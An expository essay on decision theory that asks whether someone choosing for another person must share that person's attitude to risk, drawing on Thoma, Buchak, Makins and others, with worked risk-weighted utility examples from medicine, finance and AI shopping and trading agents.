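# Acting for someone else under risk: must the agent share the person's attitude to risk, or are disclosure and agreed rules enough?

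## What a risk attitude is, and three rules for choosing on someone's behalf

Doctors, trustees, lawyers and financial advisers regularly take risks with other people's health, savings or court cases. Two people who want the same things and agree on the odds can still make opposite choices because they approach risk differently. Decision theory, the field between philosophy and economics that studies choice under uncertainty, treats this as a difference in risk attitude. Anyone who chooses for another person has to apply that person's risk attitude, their own, or one set by a rule.

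To illustrate the problem, Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, uses the example of a patient with a life-threatening condition and two possible treatments. Treatment 1 is certain to shorten her life by 2 years. Treatment 2 has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and a 90% chance of not shortening it at all. Neither treatment affects her quality of life, and she values each of her remaining years equally.

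### Scoring the two treatments

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, scores an option by its average. Give each possible result a number for how much the patient values it (its utility), multiply that number by the probability of the result, and add up the products:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

If each lost year counts as −1, Treatment 1 scores −2 and Treatment 2 scores 0.1 × (−18) + 0.9 × 0 = −1.8. Treatment 2 ranks higher because the patient loses fewer years on average.

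A patient might still take Treatment 1, because she would rather give up two years than run a one-in-ten chance of losing eighteen. Thoma finds both choices intuitively rational, and a growing number of decision theorists agree. Some defenders of expected utility theory, however, hold that only the average should count.

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarises a theory that makes room for the cautious patient. It is called risk-weighted expected utility. Start with the worst possible result, since the patient will get at least that. Then climb through the results from worst to best, and at each step add the improvement, multiplied by a weight. The weight depends on her chance of getting that far or further. In expected utility theory the weight simply equals the chance. In Buchak's theory a risk function, r, converts the chance into a weight, and different people have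 different risk functions:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The function never falls as the chance rises, and it gives impossibility a weight of 0 and certainty a weight of 1. Suppose the patient's function is r(p) = p². A 90% chance then has a weight of 0.81, and a 50% chance has a weight of only 0.25. Treatment 2's worst result is −18, and it has a 90% chance of a result 18 higher, so it scores −18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42. Treatment 1 involves no uncertainty and still scores −2, so it now ranks higher.

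The figure of 3.42 is also the patient's certainty equivalent for Treatment 2, the sure loss that she finds exactly as good as the gamble. She would accept a certain loss of up to 3.42 years to avoid the gamble. A patient who went by the average would accept no more than 1.8 years, and one with r(p) = √p, who gives extra weight to the better results, only about 0.92. The two treatments tie when the 90% chance has a weight of 8/9, or roughly 0.889, so slight caution is enough to reverse the choice here.

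The method works the same way with more than two results. Buchak compares a dull, stable job worth 4 with a start-up job that has a 20% chance of being worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The start-up job guarantees 1, with an 80% chance of 3 more, a 30% chance of another 2 on top of that, and a 1% chance of a last 1. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly better than the stable job. With r(p) = p², the start-up job's value drops to 3.10, and with r(p) = √p it rises to 4.88.

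A risk attitude is how much weight a person gives to the worse and better possible results of a choice, beyond how much she values each result and how likely it is. A risk-averse person will give up some average gain for more certainty, a risk-seeking person will give up some for a chance at a larger gain, and a risk-neutral person cares only about the average.

Most people are risk-averse, at least in experiments with money. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes an experiment in which the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury gave people ten choices between two gambles. The safer gamble paid $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one $3.85 or $0.10, and the chance of the higher payment rose with each choice. A risk-neutral person would take the safer gamble four times and then switch to the riskier one. Depending on the condition, 56 to 81%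 of participants were risk-averse, 13 to 29% risk-neutral and 6 to 15% risk-seeking.

### Values, beliefs and means

People can make a cautious choice without having a cautious attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin-flip between no cups and two. One of them cannot tolerate a second cup, so the coin-flip offers her nothing extra. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first but wants to be sure of having some coffee. Only the second drinker's choice comes from her attitude to risk. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* that the same ambiguity arises in experiments with money, where somebody who takes a small sure sum over a small chance of a large one may dislike the gamble or have no use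 for the large sum.

Expected utility theory can also accommodate caution through the utility curve. If each further lost year counts for more than the one before, so that losing 18 years is more than ten times as bad as losing 2, Treatment 1 has the higher expected utility without a risk function. The drawback, on Thoma's account, is that the curve no longer measures only how much the patient values the results. It has to represent the patient as valuing her years unequally, although she values them all equally.

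Some common preferences also can't be explained this way. The economist Maurice Allais described the most famous of them in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices are about whether to exchange an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, and everything else is equal within each pair. No utility curve for money can explain why people refuse the exchange in the first pair but accept it in the second. A risk function can, because it can give extra weight to the loss of certainty.

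Beliefs about probability are also a separate matter. A patient who goes strictly by the average will also choose Treatment 1 if she thinks the chance of the bad result is above about 11%, rather than 10%. Her doctor could change her mind with better statistics, but they wouldn't change the cautious patient's choice, because she already accepts the 10% figure.

The last distinction matters most where money is involved. Risk capacity is how large a loss a person can bear given her means and plans, whatever her attitude to risk. Someone can have a bold attitude and little capacity, like a retired man who enjoys gambling but lives on his savings, or the reverse, like a rich woman who hates to lose a dollar. An adviser therefore needs to know both to recommend an investment. The CFA Institute's *New Vistas in Risk Profiling* notes that finance has several loosely defined labels for risk capacity,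 including "capacity for loss". The UK regulator's guidance of May 2011, reproduced in Oxford Risk's *Risk Capacity and Capacity for Loss*, combines attitude and capacity in one phrase: "the risk a customer is willing and able to take".

### Acting for a principal

Lawyers and economists call a person who has someone acting on their behalf the principal, and whoever acts for them the agent. Clients, patients, beneficiaries of trusts and users of AI systems are all principals. (Decision theorists use "agent" for anyone who makes a choice, including people who choose for themselves, but the narrower sense applies here.) Some agents, such as trustees and lawyers, are also fiduciaries, which means that the law holds them to duties of loyalty and care towards the principal. A personal assistant usually works under looser terms, which Clatterbuck and colleagues describe as set by the client or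 negotiated between the two.

Two arrangements give a principal some control over the risks that her agent takes. A mandate is a set of written instructions and limits on what the agent may do, such as a list of permitted investments or a maximum sum. Disclosure means telling the principal what risks the agent takes or may take, before or after it acts. If a doctor explains beforehand that she goes by the average outcome, a cautious patient can object or find another doctor. If the doctor explains only afterwards, the patient can judge what happened, and perhaps complain or leave, but has already run the risk.

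### The three rules

Thoma sets out three main answers to which risk attitude an agent should apply. To isolate this question, she assumes that the agent and principal value the results the same way and agree on the probabilities, and that the agent knows the principal's risk attitude.

- **Deferential:** the agent should adopt the principal's risk attitude, or make a best guess at it after taking reasonable steps to find out.
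- **Required:** the agent must apply one fixed attitude, whatever the principal's attitude or the agent's own happens to be. The fixed attitude might be risk neutrality, or the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.
- **Permissive:** the agent may apply any reasonable attitude, including its own.

Applied to a doctor who has to choose between the two treatments, the rules give these results:

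| Rule | Patient with r(p) = p² | Risk-neutral patient |
|---|---|---|
| Deferential | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
| Required, with risk neutrality as the standard | Treatment 2 | Treatment 2 |
| Required, with r(p) = p² as the standard | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| Permissive | Either | Either |

It is therefore hard to tell from a single decision which rule the doctor follows. If she gives a cautious patient Treatment 1, she may be deferring to his attitude to risk, applying a cautious standard to everyone, or following her own aversion to risk.

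The required rule is already used in public policy. Health economists often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. When they compare programmes by the average number of these years gained, they apply risk neutrality to every patient, including those who are risk-averse. Thoma cites this practice as one reason the choice between the rules matters outside philosophy.

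Buchak has defended a mixed position, on which the agent must defer to the principal's attitude to risk if the agent knows it, and otherwise adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. Thoma also suggests that the demand for deference may be stronger when the choice would normally be the principal's own, as when a relative decides for a patient, than when an official makes a decision that was never any one citizen's to make. Philosophers have not agreed on any of the three rules, partly because they disagree about whether a duty to respect what a person values also covers her attitude to risk. In a July conference talk, Buchak (2026) still presented several ways to fill in a general principle, including the one she prefers.

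Disclosure and agreed rules fit most easily with the permissive rule. The doctor says she goes by the average, the patient accepts her on those terms, and she chooses Treatment 2 without considering whether he would have chosen it. They also fit with the required rule, as long as the attitude the agent discloses is the one the standard sets. The deferential rule requires more than disclosure. A doctor who knows her patient is cautious and chooses boldly for him breaks it even if she warned him. An agent can satisfy both the deferential rule and an agreed mandate if the mandate requires the agent to choose as the principal would, or if its limits happen to leave only the option the principal would have picked. But a cautious person may be content to have someone more daring act for her, a complication Thoma credits to the philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen. An agent who copies her attitude then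 departs from her wishes.

A mandate removes options before any of the three rules applies. An instruction never to accept a 5% or greater chance of losing ten years would exclude Treatment 2 no matter who was choosing. But if the mandate leaves several options, the agent still needs some risk attitude to choose among them.

### When the agent is an AI system

The same question now arises for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner. Each can try a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations or book a table at a mediocre one. Both value the fashionable meal more than twice as highly as the mediocre one, and both put their chance of getting a table at the fashionable place at about 50%. Nate tries his luck and Kate books. Suppose the mediocre dinner is worth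 1, the fashionable one 2.5 and no dinner 0. Trying for the fashionable restaurant is then worth 1.25 on average, so a risk-neutral person would choose as Nate does. With r(p) = p², trying is worth only 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625, less than the sure dinner, so a person with that risk attitude would choose as Kate does. An AI assistant that knows only the odds and how Nate and Kate rate the restaurants cannot tell that they would choose differently.

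AI agents have begun to make choices with more at stake than a bad dinner. In September, Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that the brokerage's customers would be able to use trading agents built on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI has since launched a wallet that lets its agents pay for purchases. According to Perez, in *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you*, the user approves each purchase, and the company plans to add spending limits so that agents can buy more on their own. Walmart offers caps of $50, $100 or $200 on an agent's spending, as Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports.

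Approvals and caps of this kind are simple mandates. Under a cap of $200, an agent could book a room at a hotel with a long record of good reviews, or a cheaper room at one that opened last month. Kate would probably want the first, and Nate might well want the second. Their agents could copy their attitudes to risk, as a personal representative would. Or the agents could be tools with a risk attitude chosen by the developer, which Kate and Nate accept because they know how the tools behave and have set their limits. If Kate's agent books the new hotel and the room is bad, she may complain that it took a risk she would never have taken. The developer may reply that she knew how it chose and agreed to the cap.

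## Does respect for a person extend to her attitude to risk?

Kate's complaint about the hotel is that her agent took a risk she would have refused. Suppose the agent knew she was cautious, knew what she wanted from a hotel and had the odds right. Philosophers disagree about whether she has a grievance. Most assume that an agent should go by the principal's values, so if Kate cares more about quiet than about space, the agent should look for a quiet room. They disagree about whether the agent should respect her caution in the same way as her love of quiet.

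### Welfare and autonomy

Two arguments support the deferential rule. The welfare argument starts from the premise that an agent should do what is in the principal's interest. When the results are uncertain, the agent is choosing a gamble for her, and according to the argument, whether a gamble is in her interest depends on her attitude to risk as well as on her values and the odds. If so, Treatment 1 is in the cautious patient's interest and Treatment 2 is in the risk-neutral patient's, even though both value their years in the same way.

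Buchak (2016), in *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial*, applies this thinking to early trials of possible HIV cures, some of which seem to offer volunteers more medical risk than benefit. Suppose that, compared with staying out, a trial offers a 10% chance of a benefit and a 90% chance of a harm. A volunteer who goes by the average wants the benefit to be at least 9 times as large as the harm. One with r(p) = p² wants it to be at least 99 times as large, and one with r(p) = √p accepts about 2.2 times. Buchak argues that reasonable people can require different ratios, so researchers should defer to each volunteer's considered preferences. They would then accept some bold volunteers whom a rule based on averages would turn away, and they would need to offer cautious ones better odds. They would also have to find out why people sign up, because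 some volunteers want to help science or overestimate the chance of a cure, and neither is an attitude to risk.

The autonomy argument is that an agent who stands in for a competent person should respect her right to decide for herself, and that her attitude to risk is part of how she decides. The argument doesn't depend on what is good for her. Thoma, in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, attributes a version of it to the philosopher Julian Jonker, who holds that respect for autonomy requires the agent to choose as the principal would have chosen, perhaps with an exception for choices that clearly go against her interests. Thoma also cites the philosopher Lisa Hecht for the charge that an agent who sets the principal's attitude aside is objectionably paternalistic. The charge can hold even if the principal benefits from the choice.

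Some philosophers appeal directly to intuition. Buchak (2017) says in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* that if we know which risks a person is willing to take, we think we must choose for him as he would choose for himself. She leaves open whether the agent must know the person's attitude to risk in general, in the relevant part of life, or only in the choice at hand, and whether the agent must follow an unreasonable attitude. Other philosophers don't share the intuition, and one thinks that an agent may knowingly be more cautious than the person he serves.

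### Choosing more cautiously than the principal

Bovens (2014), in *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects*, replies to Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve. They argue that a planner choosing for someone has strong reason to follow that person's own preferences between gambles, if those preferences are rational and fully informed. Suppose a person is indifferent between 10 units for certain and an even chance of 16 or 4. The units already reflect her attitude to risk, so the planner has no further caution to add on her behalf. Bovens thinks the planner may still value the gamble at less than 10. With the formula he uses, a moderate amount of extra caution lowers that value to 9.

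Bovens's reason is that good people find it harder to get over a gamble they lost for somebody else than one they lost for themselves. A planner can fully understand why a person wants to take a risk and still refuse to let the bad result "happen on my watch". Bovens considers this refusal permissible but not obligatory.

Thoma points out that if the planner's distress is simply something bad for the planner, it belongs among the results of the choice, and a planner who counts it is no longer choosing purely for the other person's sake. The distress must instead be a sign that the planner may choose the risk attitude because she is responsible for the gamble. But then it is unclear why she may only add caution. A bold planner might say that she couldn't bear to deprive someone of a chance at a decent life. Bovens's argument therefore supports the permissive rule, which also allows boldness,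 unless he has a separate reason to favour caution.

Studies of how people choose for others give little support to a norm of deference or of special caution. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu, who found that what people choose for others is relatively unrelated to what they predict those others would choose. People take less risk for others than for themselves in some settings and more in different settings. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, tested professionals and found almost no difference between their risk preferences for themselves and for other people. If agents have a duty to defer, many seem to neglect it. That is some reason to prefer the permissive rule, though not a strong one, because people neglect many real duties.

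### A reckless bet that pays off

Thoma suggests settling what a risk attitude is before asking whether an agent must defer to it. On the intrinsic view, people like or dislike chances for their own sake. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley hold that a person can have desires about a 10% chance of losing 18 years, just as she has desires about losing them. Paul Weirich holds that she can dislike the riskiness of an option in itself, on top of whatever she expects the option to bring. (He accepts different degrees of risk aversion as rational, but not risk-seeking.)

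Buchak takes the instrumental view, on which everything a person values for its own sake is in the results, and her risk attitude is her strategy for pursuing them. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) describes the strategy as a balance between prudence (making sure that things don't go too badly) and venturesomeness (keeping open the chance that they go very well).

Thoma tests the two views with a bold choice that happens to turn out well. A financial version makes the stakes easier to measure. A client gives her adviser $10,000 that she can afford to lose. Each dollar matters to her as much as the next, and her risk function is r(p) = p². The adviser knows all this and could leave the money in cash, but he puts it into a start-up with an even chance of returning $24,000 or nothing. The bet is worth $12,000 on average, but to the client it is worth only 0.5² × $24,000 =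 $6,000. By her standards, making the bet is as bad as losing $4,000 for certain. The start-up succeeds, and she hears about the bet only when the $24,000 arrives, so she never worried about it. The question is whether she has still lost something.

On the instrumental view she has lost nothing, because she wanted money and now has more of it, even if she would have gone about it differently. On the intrinsic view she has lost something, because for a while she was without the security that she values for its own sake. Her loss may still be smaller than her gain. If riskiness is simply subtracted from the average, as on Weirich's approach, the risk was as bad for her as losing $6,000, and she is still $8,000 better off than if the money had stayed in cash. She can say that the adviser took something from her, but not that she is worse off overall.

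The welfare argument works on the intrinsic view, because dislike of risk is then one of the client's values, and an adviser who has to follow her values has to follow this one too. On the instrumental view, an adviser who pursues her ends and takes only reasonable risks is already pursuing her good, even if she would have pursued it differently. Thoma cites an unpublished handout in which Jacob Nebel and Buchak go further, arguing that when reasonable risk attitudes rank two gambles differently, it is indeterminate which gamble is better for a person, whatever her own attitude. This is in tension with Buchak's earlier argument about HIV trials, which Thoma reads as a claim about what is in people's interests.

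The two views also differ on what counts as harm. Clatterbuck and colleagues explain that, on the intrinsic view, an AI agent harms its user if it acts on a risk function she does not endorse. On the instrumental view, the agent harms her if it causes her a loss or exposes her to an unreasonable chance of one.

Whether the autonomy argument holds on the instrumental view depends on how much a person's strategy matters to who she is. Thoma imagines a shopper who always takes the left of two identical lettuces. Someone who shops for her and takes the one on the right shows her no disrespect. Caution may matter more, since it may be part of a person's character, or a kind of resolution about how to weigh good and bad possibilities, as Dylan Murray and Buchak have argued. But a resolution normally puts pressure on the person who made it, and it isn't obvious that anyone who acts for her has to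 keep it too.

A client may be timid with money, regret it, and hire an adviser because he is bolder. People generally want an agent to pursue their own ends, though, so an agent seems less bound by a client's attitude to risk than by her values. The timid client is more of a problem for the deferential rule than for the autonomy argument. If autonomy gives her a say over how other people act for her, the adviser respects it by being bold, because she asked him to be. But he needs to know how she wants him to choose, and he can't work that out from the choices she makes for herself.

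A client's attitude to risk may well be a mixture of the two kinds, and Thoma cites some possible evidence that people's attitudes are. The adviser might then be obliged to defer to part of her caution but not the rest, and it would be hard to tell the parts apart. Asking whether she would mind a risky bet that paid off wouldn't settle it, because she might mind only that the adviser had ignored her.

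### When the agent does not know her attitude

Buchak holds that an agent should defer to the person's attitude to risk if the agent knows it, and otherwise default to the most cautious reasonable attitude. She calls this the Risk Principle.

Buchak gives the example of an acquaintance who has hurt his shoulder. He is in moderate pain, and the injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly ease a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks that he could reasonably choose either for himself, but that a helper who doesn't know his attitude to risk should apply ice. A helper who applied heat would be open to criticism even if it worked and even if the acquaintance would have chosen it himself. If a pulled muscle were very unlikely, heat would be fine.

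Buchak treats ordinary tastes differently from attitudes to risk. Someone buying ice cream for a friend can pick either chocolate or vanilla if she doesn't know which he likes, and learning that most people prefer chocolate is a good enough reason to buy chocolate. But learning that most people would take a certain risk is not a good enough reason to take it for him if a sizeable minority would refuse.

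She explains this by saying that a person who could have done better under a different choice is owed a justification, and that the worse off he is, the stronger it must be. If the acquaintance is in intense pain because heat was used on a pulled muscle, it sounds irresponsible to tell him that heat would have worked on a spasm. If he has a spasm and ice gives him no relief, it sounds reasonable to tell him that heat might have caused intense pain. But if he was known to be willing to take the risk, a better justification for using heat is that the risk was worth it to him.

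This gives Buchak a reason for deference that does not require anyone to value chances for their own sake. If the start-up had failed, the adviser could not have told his client that the bet was worth it to her, because he knew that it wasn't. It succeeded, so she has no bad result to ask about. But he didn't know it would succeed when he placed the bet, so he should have been able to justify the bet to her whatever the result.

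Buchak guesses that a person can reasonably give the worse half of the possible results five times as much weight as the better half, but not much more. She accepts that this is far more cautious than most people are. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, notes that this attitude gives a 50% chance a weight of 1/6. At that weight, the start-up bet is worth only $4,000. A mildly cautious client, who gave a 50% chance a weight of 0.45, would value the bet at $10,800 and want to take it. An adviser who followed Buchak's guess without knowing the client's attitude would leave her money in cash.

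One objection is that people can also complain about too much caution. Buchak answers with the example of a carpool driver who discovers that the seat belts in the back don't work. The driver would need everyone's permission to set off without fixing the belts, but not to be late because she was fixing them, even if it turned out that everyone would have preferred to go without. Buchak admits that she doesn't know why the two choices differ in this way, and says only that her principle fits how people treat such cases. But a crash without a seat belt is so much worse than being late that a risk-neutral driver might well fix the belts too, so the example is weak evidence for a default much more cautious than risk neutrality.

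Investment is a harder case for the principle. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial planner who is more cautious than the client, which makes the client less likely to lose her original investment but also less likely to make a large gain. They see no reason why losing future income should matter much less than losing past income, and they argue that assuming it does already assumes a strong kind of risk aversion. They note that the law more readily compensates people for actual losses than for missed gains, but add that other writers have used risk aversion to explain that practice.

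A bold client with r(p) = √p would value the start-up bet at about $17,000, so by her own standards she misses a gain of about $7,000 if her adviser leaves her money in cash. That is more than the $4,000 the cautious client loses, by her own standards, when the adviser takes the bet. Cautious clients are more common, which is a reason to lean towards caution, but not to go as far as Buchak does.

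Caution is also less attractive when the safe option is bad. In *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, Hecht argues that an agent may sometimes choose a riskier option for another person even if it is worse on average, and that this is easier to justify when only bad options are available. Suppose a person needs 10 units for a minimally decent life. A safe option would give her 5, while a gamble would give her a 20% chance of 15 and an 80% chance of 2. The gamble averages 4.6, but the safe option guarantees that she falls short. Hecht looks for a justification that the person could accept however the gamble turned out. If she ends up with 2, the agent can at least tell her that the gamble was her only chance of a decent life.

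According to Thoma, Jonker draws the opposite conclusion, that vulnerability gives agents especially strong reasons to be cautious when they don't know people's attitudes to risk, for example in development policy. This disagreement may be partly about values rather than risk. If reaching a decent life matters enormously to the person, 15 is worth far more than three times as much to her as 5, and a risk-neutral agent would take the gamble as well.

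Mogensen accepts the concern for other people's risk attitudes but argues that it is hard to extend to choices that affect more than one person. In his example, one choice affects both Afryea and Beom-seok, who have the same cautious attitude. Under option F, Afryea gets $1 million for certain and Beom-seok has a 10% chance of $5 million. Under option E, Afryea has an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, while Beom-seok has an 11% chance of $1 million. Both prefer F. But their prizes depend on the same lottery draw, and whichever ticket comes up, E and F pay out the same two amounts and differ at most in who gets which. An agent who considers only their total welfare will therefore be indifferent between the options, however cautious she is. To respect their attitudes, she has to work out what each gamble is worth to each person before combining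 the results.

That method fails for people who exist in only some of the possible outcomes, because they have no level of welfare in the others. Mogensen therefore doubts Buchak's claim that respect for risk attitudes supports great caution on behalf of future generations. An adviser with one living client faces neither problem.

The agent's risk attitude also matters less when the agent takes many small, independent risks. Buchak compares a coin-flip for $10 or nothing with a sure $4. For a cautious person with r(p) = p², one flip is worth only $2.50, so she takes the $4. But a hundred flips are worth about $472 to her, compared with $400 for a hundred sure payments, because the gains and losses largely even out. Zhou's Princeton thesis, *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others* (2026), uses this to build a rule for acting on behalf of people whose attitudes are unknown. Under this rule, agents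 should go by the average in frequent decisions. They may use any reasonable attitude in infrequent decisions for a few people, but must avoid risk in infrequent decisions for many.

Buchak has also tried to give her principle a deeper justification, in a 2021 manuscript that Thoma describes. It treats a risky choice for one person as a matter of fairness among that person's possible future selves, with special concern for the worst-off. Thoma replies that the worst-off self is just as badly off when the agent knows the person's attitude to risk, so the argument would support caution even for someone known to be bold, which Buchak's principle rules out. In her July talk, Buchak (2026) again connected risky choices for one person with the distribution of benefits and burdens across people, and proposed a single framework for known and unknown attitudes.

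### Agreeing to the agent's attitude

Buchak leaves open whether what permits an agent to take a risk for someone is his knowledge that she would want it or her consent. A client can consent without wanting the particular risk. Suppose the adviser had told his client at their first meeting that he chooses investments by their average return and sometimes puts $10,000 into a start-up that may return nothing. She signed on those terms but is as cautious as ever.

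Her consent answers most of the autonomy argument. The adviser doesn't override her decision, because she decided to let him choose this way. If the start-up fails, he still can't tell her that the bet was worth it to her, but he can tell her that she agreed to his way of choosing. Consent also lets a cautious person have a bolder agent when she wants one.

His answer is good only if she understood what his attitude would mean in practice, including the chance of losing everything she gave him. She also needs a real alternative, such as another adviser or the right to exclude start-ups. Her consent covers only the attitude he described, so if he becomes bolder he has to ask her again. Even full consent may not justify extreme risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues question whether a developer should offer a financial assistant that might put everything into lottery tickets, even though they think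 users who select an AI agent's risk profile take some responsibility for the risk.

The welfare argument is different, because the bet is still worth only $6,000 to the client after she has signed her consent. On the instrumental view this is not a problem, since a reasonable bet was never against her interest. On the intrinsic view, the bet still exposes her to something she dislikes for its own sake, and her consent does not make that any better for her.

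Her consent can still be evidence that the arrangement as a whole suits her. She may think the adviser is good at picking start-ups, or know that without him she would never invest at all. Choosing an adviser is also risky, and she does it with her own attitude to risk. If she knew his record and could have gone elsewhere, he has good reason to believe she thought his boldness was worth it. If he was the only adviser her employer offered, or she signed without reading the terms, he can infer very little from her signature about whether his bets are good for her.

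## Doctors and relatives choosing for patients

A doctor normally explains the treatments and their risks, and the patient chooses. Unlike the adviser, who asked his client to accept his attitude to risk, the doctor doesn't ask the patient to accept hers. This practice, known as informed consent, lets the patient apply her own attitude without anyone having to measure her risk function. For example, she can turn down Treatment 2 if she hears that it has a 10% chance of shortening her life by 18 years.

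In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects a patient's choice even when it looks reckless or timid. An unwise decision is not enough to show that she lacks the capacity to decide. She must be able to understand, remember and weigh the relevant information, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, and to communicate her decision.

Even when a patient consents to treatment, the doctor decides which treatments are reasonable to offer, which tests to order and whether to suggest a night in hospital. Her own attitude to risk can affect all of these decisions. *Medical decision‐making under risk and uncertainty*, an article about anaesthetists, reviews studies in which risk-averse doctors were more likely to admit patients with acute chest pain and to order scans. In one study, risk-seeking doctors admitted fewer patients who turned out not to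 be having a heart attack. A patient may therefore consent to every step and still get more cautious care than she would have chosen.

### Makins's argument for deference

In *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, Makins (2023) argues that doctors should follow the patient's attitude to risk when they choose for her. He imagines a doctor who can't tell whether a patient has a mostly harmless condition or a severe and disabling one. The only treatment cures the severe condition, does nothing for the harmless one, and has unpleasant side effects either way. Treating her is the safer choice because it rules out the worst result.

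Makins gives no figures, but suppose the side effects score −1, the untreated severe condition −5 and the harmless condition 0, and the chance of the severe condition is 15%. Withholding the treatment scores −0.75 on average, so a risk-neutral patient would rather go without it. For a patient with r(p) = p², withholding it scores −5 + 0.7225 × 5, or about −1.39, so she would rather be treated.

Doctors widely accept that the patient should judge how bad a treatment's side effects would be for her. Makins calls this the deference principle, and he argues that the reasons for it, autonomy and the patient's welfare, apply equally to risk. A doctor who tries to choose as the patient would have chosen will get it wrong if he ignores her caution. Some philosophers think a person's welfare consists in getting what she prefers, and others think her preferences are only good evidence of what benefits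 her. On both views, Makins sees no reason to count her preference for milder side effects but not her preference for less risk.

Makins then considers Buchak's instrumental view, on which a risk attitude is a strategy rather than a desire. Some patients decide by listing pros and cons and others go on instinct, and nobody expects a doctor to imitate them. Makins is inclined to think that risk attitudes are more like desires than Buchak's view allows. Weiss Goitiandia, in *Should Doctors Take More Risks When Treating Risk-Seeking Patients*, quotes Makins's suggestion that this may be easier to see in medicine because the options there are unusually concrete.

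Makins also describes two patients who pose a problem for simple deference. One always plays it safe with her health and wishes she didn't, because she keeps missing out on benefits. The other habitually takes risks and thinks himself foolhardy. Makins says a doctor would be wrong to copy an attitude that the patient rejects. He therefore revises the principle so that doctors follow the attitude the patient endorses on reflection, much as a friend might help a smoker quit rather than hand him the cigarette he wants now. The revision is also meant to answer the instrumental objection, because a patient can have desires about her strategy even if the strategy itself is not a desire.

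This answer only partly works. A patient may be proud of deciding on instinct, but her doctor has no duty to decide that way for her. The doctor's duty seems to depend on how she wants other people to choose for her, which may differ from how she chooses and from how she would like to choose. Most patients, unlike the timid client who hires a bold adviser, have not made these wishes clear.

### The replies to Makins

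The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published several short replies in the same issue. In one of them, *On the elusiveness of higher-order risk attitudes*, Debrabander (2023) finds it less obvious what role patients' risk attitudes should play than what role their views of the outcomes should play. He points out that Makins's extension works only if the two are sufficiently alike and doctors can reliably find out their patients' risk attitudes.

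Makins notes that financial planners, management consultants and public officials already have ways to measure risk attitudes. *Novel assessment of risk tolerance in acute healthcare settings* reports a later attempt to do this in British hospitals. The study asked 338 staff, patients and carers to choose between sure and risky amounts of money, such as £70 for certain or a gamble paying either £160 or £20, and between sure and risky numbers of healthy days. Their tolerance for risk varied widely, which is a reason not to assume one typical patient. But the questions measure how people choose, and Makins's revised principle requires doctors to know which way of choosing the patient endorses.

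Other critics say that many patients have never expressed a view about their own attitude to risk, and may not want to. They also ask why a doctor should consider what the patient thinks of her attitude but not what she thinks of that opinion. Some find the revised principle more paternalistic than the simple one because it gives full weight only to preferences the patient has reflected on.

Makins's critics also complain that he never clearly defines "higher-order risk attitudes". Economists use the phrase for finer features of the utility curve, such as a positive third derivative (prudence) or a negative fourth derivative (temperance). Makins means a patient's attitudes towards her own attitude to risk, so much of this dispute is about words. The critics' better objection is that these attitudes change with the setting and with how someone presents the choice. A patient might accept an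 operation on hearing that 90 in 100 people survive it but refuse on hearing that 10 in 100 die, so a doctor who wants to defer to her would have to decide which answer reflects her own attitude.

Kelley (2023), in *Higher-order desires, risk attitudes and respect for autonomy*, separates patients who endorse their attitude to risk from patients who wish they had a different one. She agrees that deference may extend to a cautious patient who is glad to be cautious. She is less sure about a cautious patient who wishes she were bold, because a doctor who acts on that wish will take risks that the patient, as she is now, would refuse.

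In *Defending deference*, his reply to the critics, Makins says that any theory linking preferences to autonomy or well-being faces a familiar tension. If the link is too close, the theory has to accept preferences that seem obviously bad for the patient, but loosening it gives the doctor more room to overrule her.

If a patient is awake and able to decide, her doctor can avoid most of this dispute by asking how she feels about risk. *Autonomy requires more curiosity less deference to risk*, another reply, argues that since doctors must already explain uncertain benefits in relation to uncertain risks, it seems reasonable to explore the patient's feelings about risk too. A patient who wishes she were less cautious can then reconsider before she consents. If the patient is unconscious, someone else has to apply an attitude to risk for her.

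### Two legal standards

Laws generally require someone choosing for a patient to follow one of two standards. Under substituted judgement, the decision-maker tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. Under best interests, the decision-maker chooses what is best for the patient, taking account of what she wanted.

Illinois's *Health Care Surrogate Act* starts with substituted judgement. When an adult patient can't decide and has no directive or health care agent that covers the situation, a surrogate, usually a close relative, decides for her. The decision must come as near as possible to "what the patient would have done or intended". For life-sustaining treatment, the surrogate must also work out, where possible, how the patient would have weighed its burdens and benefits. The Act does not mention attitudes to risk, but when the burdens and benefits are uncertain, the surrogate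 can't work out how the patient would have weighed them without some idea of how she felt about risk.

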